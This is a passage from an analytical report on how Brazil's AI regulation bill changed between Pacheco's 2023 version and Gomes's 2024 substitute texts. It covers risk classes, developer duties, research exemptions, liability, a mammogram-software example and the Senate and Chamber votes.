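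Fernandes also came closest of the speakers to asking for a research exemption. He wanted the law to distinguish people who develop AI for the market from those who do not, and he had independent developers in mind. The distinction would also have helped a university laboratory that shares a model without selling it, but it would not have been enough for a centre like CEIA, which builds systems with companies that intend to use them.

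## How the bill's text changed, 2023 to 2026

On 24 April 2024, Gomes presented a preliminary text to the CTIA that would exempt some research from the law. He filed a full substitute text in June and revised it in July, November and December. Most of his changes eased the bill's requirements for companies, though he also added bans, rules for generative AI and payment for artists.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the hearings. In the transcript for 24 April, Senado Federal's *15ª* (2024), Gomes says he had drawn on the hearings, on letters and technical notes sent to his office, and on seminars he had attended. He also said there had been more than 140 public hearings. The CTIA had held ten by then, so he was presumably counting other events. For a few changes he named those who had persuaded him, mostly industry associations, but for most he named nobody. In his June report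 he thanks about 30 organisations as a group, but not UFG or CEIA. Whether in April, June or December, he did not credit Soares with any change.

### Definitions

Article 4 of the June text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the data or information it receives, how to produce results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The word "content" is new and extends the definition to systems that generate text and images. Gomes also dropped Pacheco's reference to machine learning and logic, so whether a system is covered now depends largely on what "infers" means. The maker of Zaniboni's keyword filter for CVs could now argue that the filter is not an AI system because a program with fixed rules does not infer.

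Gomes did not limit the definition to systems that affect people. He accepted in his report that spell-checkers, antivirus programs and most video games need no special rules, but he left them in the definition and relied on the risk classes to keep the legal duties for them light.

The number of categories of AI agent rose from two to three. A developer builds the system, a distributor makes it available to others, and a deployer uses it in its own name or for its own benefit. Speakers on both sides had asked for more categories in October 2023, but Gomes does not say that he made the change in response. Article 4 also defines general-purpose AI and generative AI, which Pacheco's bill had not defined separately.

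### Risk classes

Article 13 of the June text adds three bans to the excessive-risk class, covering autonomous weapons, systems that make it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that predict from people's traits or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime. The coalition that Iris belongs to had asked for bans on autonomous weapons and predictive policing. But article 14 permits systems that authorities use to predict offences by profiling individuals, because it classes them as high-risk. Gomes does not explain how the two articles fit together.

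He loosened the rules on live facial recognition. Pacheco's bill required both a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation. Article 13 drops the requirement for a federal law and requires prior authorisation only in criminal investigations, although it keeps a general requirement of judicial control. It would also let police use the technology to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, as long as they told a judge immediately.

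The high-risk list shrank from 14 purposes to 13. The only biometric systems it now covers are those that recognise emotions, and it excludes systems that merely confirm who someone is. Zaniboni had complained about phones that recognise their owners, but the June report links this change to an amendment by Viana. Gomes argued that mass use had shown that biometric identification is generally incapable of significant harm. This argument is reasonable for unlocking a phone but much less so for a police search, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

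Viana's amendment would also have taken credit scoring off the high-risk list. Gomes refused, writing that it must stay high-risk because it has serious consequences for people. Yet article 14 no longer mentions credit scoring. To classify it as high-risk, a regulator would have to treat credit as an essential private service, which article 14 does cover, and a bank could dispute that.

In June, Gomes also added a high-risk purpose, large-scale automated recommendation of content by internet companies that want people to spend more time on their services, but he removed it before the committee voted. According to the transcript for 5 December in Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), he thought the item was too generic and could harm freedom of expression, and he credited amendments by Senators Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus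 and Izalci Lucas. He also stopped regulators from using risks to the integrity of information as a ground for adding to the high-risk list.

Senator Humberto Costa still wanted the bill to protect the integrity of information. He told the committee that the bill dealt with those who produce AI, not those who spread its output, and that people who pay for an AI-written article should get accurate information. Later in the meeting, Marcos Rogério said that such rules could create a "ministry of truth", because someone would have to decide what was reliable. His objection is fairly strong against a general duty to protect the integrity of information, but weaker against the item on recommendations, which depended on a system's scale and purpose and did not require anyone to judge whether a post was true.

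Brasil de Fato reported shortly before the vote that Google, Meta and the industry confederation CNI were resisting the bill. Google and Meta stood to gain from the removal, but that does not show that they brought it about.

Pacheco's article 18 had let the authority add to the bans. Articles 15 and 16 no longer did, but the authority could still add high-risk uses after consulting the public. Gomes kept the high-risk list open because he thought a fixed one would give an unfair advantage to companies whose dangerous uses were not on it. In December he strengthened regulators' duty to give reasons for any addition.

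### What developers must do

Pacheco's bill made the supplier assess the risk of its own system before selling it. Article 12 of the June text gave this duty to both developer and deployer and made them keep the records for five years, although sector regulators could simplify or waive the duty. By December the assessment was only good practice. Gomes said he had loosened the rules considerably out of respect for economic freedom. Making the assessment voluntary was probably his largest concession to developers, because a company that never classifies its system may not notice that it has high-risk duties.

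For high-risk systems, article 18 of the June text keeps the documentation, logs, tests and measures to make results explainable, and adds a person or committee responsible for governance. AI agents need only make reasonable efforts, in line with the state of the art. This partly meets Zaniboni's objection that nobody can explain every output of a neural network. But the article also calls for training data that are complete and free of errors, which is unrealistic for most large datasets.

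Articles 25 to 31 keep the algorithmic impact assessment. Pacheco's text required the assessors to be functionally independent, whereas article 26 lets regulators decide when outsiders must carry out the assessment. Article 28 adds public participation where possible, depending on the risk and the size of the organisation. In December Gomes said he had removed "excessive" requirements from these assessments, but he did not list them.

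The rights of people affected by AI systems also changed. Pacheco's bill gave all of them a right to an explanation, normally within fifteen days. Article 6 of the June text limits this right to systems that are high-risk or have significant legal effects, and article 7 replaces the deadline with a "reasonable" time. Mattiuzzo had criticised the bill for giving people the same rights at every level of risk. Araújo had objected that the bill waived human review only where it was impossible, and article 8 now also waives it where it would take disproportionate effort. Both changes resemble what the speakers wanted, but Gomes credits neither speaker.

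The June text also has a section on general-purpose and generative AI, which requires developers of general-purpose models to test for foreseeable risks with independent experts, document the risks they cannot remove and write instructions that later developers can understand. By December these duties applied only to models that pose a systemic risk. Senator Alessandro Vieira's amendments extended them to generative AI and clarified that the instructions must also serve distributors and deployers.

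### Research and startups

Gomes said in April that the research exemption covered systems that researchers were developing in a controlled environment and would not put on the market, unless the systems were high-risk. Article 1 of the June text has no high-risk exception. It exempts testing, development and research whose purpose remains exclusively scientific, though consumer, data-protection and environmental law still apply. A university could therefore build an experimental diagnostic system without taking on the bill's high-risk duties.

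Gomes said in April that he had added exemptions at the request of "various sectors". He did not mention Fernandes, who had asked for something similar. In December, Gomes rejected an amendment to widen the exemptions, saying the one for science was already broad. The science exemption would help CEIA with basic research but probably not with much of its work for companies, because a project that a company intends to sell is not exclusively scientific.

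The copyright exception is similarly limited. Article 60 of the June text lets research and educational institutions mine protected works for text and data only for non-commercial purposes and with lawful access, and it excludes institutions controlled by or affiliated with a for-profit AI company. Other articles require developers to disclose the protected works they used, let copyright holders refuse the use of their works, and provide for payment when the system is commercial. Soares had worried in 2021 that copyright holders could make data harder to use, and these provisions give them more power to do so.

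In April, Gomes presented open-source software as an exception to the law, provided it was not high-risk. Article 1 of the June text instead subjects it to a simplified set of duties, which the government would define later. High-risk systems and general-purpose models do not qualify for the simplified duties.

Article 65 requires regulators to set different criteria for small businesses and startups that help develop Brazil's technology industry. Article 53 gives these firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes and lets the authority reduce their compliance costs. Neither article expressly gives universities the same treatment. Araújo's tools for weaker students might still fall outside the high-risk class, because article 14 covers educational systems only if they are used to decide who gets a place or to assess or monitor students.

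The incentives chapter provides for investment in research, computing resources for small companies and research centres, and training in AI. Gomes thanked CNI and the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede for persuading him that such a chapter was needed. He also partly accepted an amendment by Senator Vanderlan Cardoso that would have required the federal government to fund AI education and research. Cardoso represents Goiás (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 16ª Reunião*, 2024), and CEIA would have been an obvious candidate for the money, but the June report does not link the amendment to Soares or his university.

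### Liability and supervision

Gomes removed Pacheco's strict liability rule for high-risk systems. The June text applies the Consumer Protection Code to consumers and the Civil Code to other cases. He argued that many AI systems were already part of daily life and that these laws had proved adequate. This argument is less persuasive for new systems whose failures are hard to trace, but he kept some protection for victims. A judge may shift the burden of proof if the victim cannot reasonably show how the system caused the damage. The judge must also consider whether the system is high-risk when applying the Civil Code's rule on dangerous activities.

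The June text also creates a national system of AI regulation and governance (SIA). Sector regulators supervise AI in their own fields, while a central authority issues general rules and covers activities without a regulator. In April Gomes had thanked health, finance, retail and technology associations for persuading him to use the existing regulators. He also favoured the ANPD as the central authority, if the government strengthened it. According to Correio Braziliense (2025), the bill that reached the Chamber gave the ANPD that role.

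Pacheco's bill would have taken effect a year after publication. The June text allows two years for most provisions but only 180 days for the bans and the rules on general-purpose AI.

### An example: software that reads mammograms

Suppose a hospital buys software from a company to mark suspicious areas on mammograms, and a doctor makes the diagnosis. Under Pacheco's bill, the software would have been high-risk because article 17 covered health applications, including aids to diagnosis. The company would have had to assess the risk before selling the software. After that, the company and the hospital would have had largely the same duties, including documentation, tests and an impact assessment. If the software missed a tumour and this harmed the patient, both could have faced strict liability.

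Article 14 of the June text covers health software that assists diagnosis or medical procedures only when there is a relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity. Software that can miss a cancer should meet that test easily. The company might argue that the doctor's supervision removes the risk, and it could quote Gomes's report, which cites medical diagnosis as a field where human supervision already controls risk satisfactorily. That argument would be weak if doctors came to rely on the software, and article 8 includes a warning about excessive trust in a system's results.

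A program that only checked whether the image was sharp enough would probably not be high-risk, because article 16 excludes intermediate technologies that do not influence the decision. It is less clear whether Rollo's system for shortening the wait for breast cancer treatment would be high-risk. It does not make a diagnosis, but article 14 separately covers systems that set priorities for essential public services such as medical care.

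In the June text the company, as developer, must make sure that the software meets all the governance requirements. The hospital, as deployer, must make its own preliminary assessment and keep documentation suited to its role, so it would no longer have to describe design decisions that only the company knows. Both still count as AI agents, however, and article 25 does not specify which of them must carry out the impact assessment. The patient can ask for an explanation and a human review. The health regulator, Anvisa, can relax the duties or decide that a type of software is not high-risk.

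By December the bill no longer required the company or the hospital to make the preliminary assessment. They would presumably still have to make an impact assessment, since Gomes said only that he had made its rules more flexible. None of the changes he read out on 5 December concerned health, so the test of relevant risk probably stayed in the bill. He also rejected amendments that would have kept an AI agent's role the same if only the purpose changed, so the hospital could take on new duties if it started using the software to decide which patients to treat first.

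A patient harmed at a private hospital would normally rely on the Consumer Protection Code, which already makes most businesses liable without proof of fault. The loss of Pacheco's special rule would matter more in a dispute between the hospital and the company.

### Pontes's amendments

Pontes told the committee in April 2024 that the law could set the method for assessing risk, but that experts would have to keep reviewing the results in each sector, because a low-risk use could become high-risk when the technology changed. He said AI helps save lives in health care, and argued that Brazil ran a greater risk by not using AI than by using it. His testimony supports letting Anvisa update the rules for mammogram software, but it does not show which duties should apply to the software today.

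He also thought users should share responsibility because, unlike ordinary software, AI changes its algorithm as people use it. That is true of some systems, but not of models whose weights stay fixed during use.

Gomes adopted only the principles from the alternative bill that Pontes had filed in November 2023. Pontes had also proposed assessing risk by probability and impact. The June text tells regulators to consider how likely and how serious a harm is, but Gomes did not credit Pontes with that part.

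Gomes later listed seven more of Pontes's amendments as partly accepted. He linked numbers 59 and 62 to changes in the law's scope and in the rights of people affected by high-risk systems, and numbers 63, 65, 66, 76 and 97 to the lighter rules on impact assessments. He did not describe any of the seven as related to health. They also came too late to have caused the narrowing of the health category in the June text, because Gomes filed that text on 7 June and the numbering of amendments had reached only 55 by 18 June. The committee rejected two others that Pontes filed in July, numbers 128 and 129.

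It is unclear how much Pontes achieved, even on impact assessments. Gomes credited the change to ten amendments by six senators. The seven by Pontes were missing from the list of accepted amendments on 28 November but appeared on it five days later. Gomes said he had already accepted them but forgotten to say so. Pontes was absent when the committee voted.

### The votes and the Chamber of Deputies

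Gomes read out a new version on 28 November 2024, and the committee planned to vote on 3 December. It delayed the meeting by two days while he dealt with another round of amendments. On 5 December it approved the substitute text without a recorded count. The bill went onto the full Senate's agenda the same day, but the senators postponed the decision to 10 December.

Several senators had said they would use the floor debate to reopen the argument about freedom of expression, but the parties withdrew all their requests for separate votes. The Senate adopted the committee's text by symbolic vote, in which senators do not vote individually. It made one wording change, in article 44, so the December changes to risk classes and developers' duties all survived. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* names three opponents, Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho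 and Eduardo Girão. The Senate's record of Pacheco's bill also lists Magno Malta.

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. Orlando Silva, one of three deputies who attended Gomes's presentation in April 2024, had hoped that the two houses could agree on a common text before the Senate voted. The Chamber instead held its own hearings between May and September 2025, and its rapporteur for the bill is Aguinaldo Ribeiro. The Chamber postponed its vote in June 2026, and the bill was still there on 1 October 2026. If the deputies amend it, the Senate will have to consider their changes before the bill can become law. Companies and hospitals have no duties under any of these versions until the bill becomes law.
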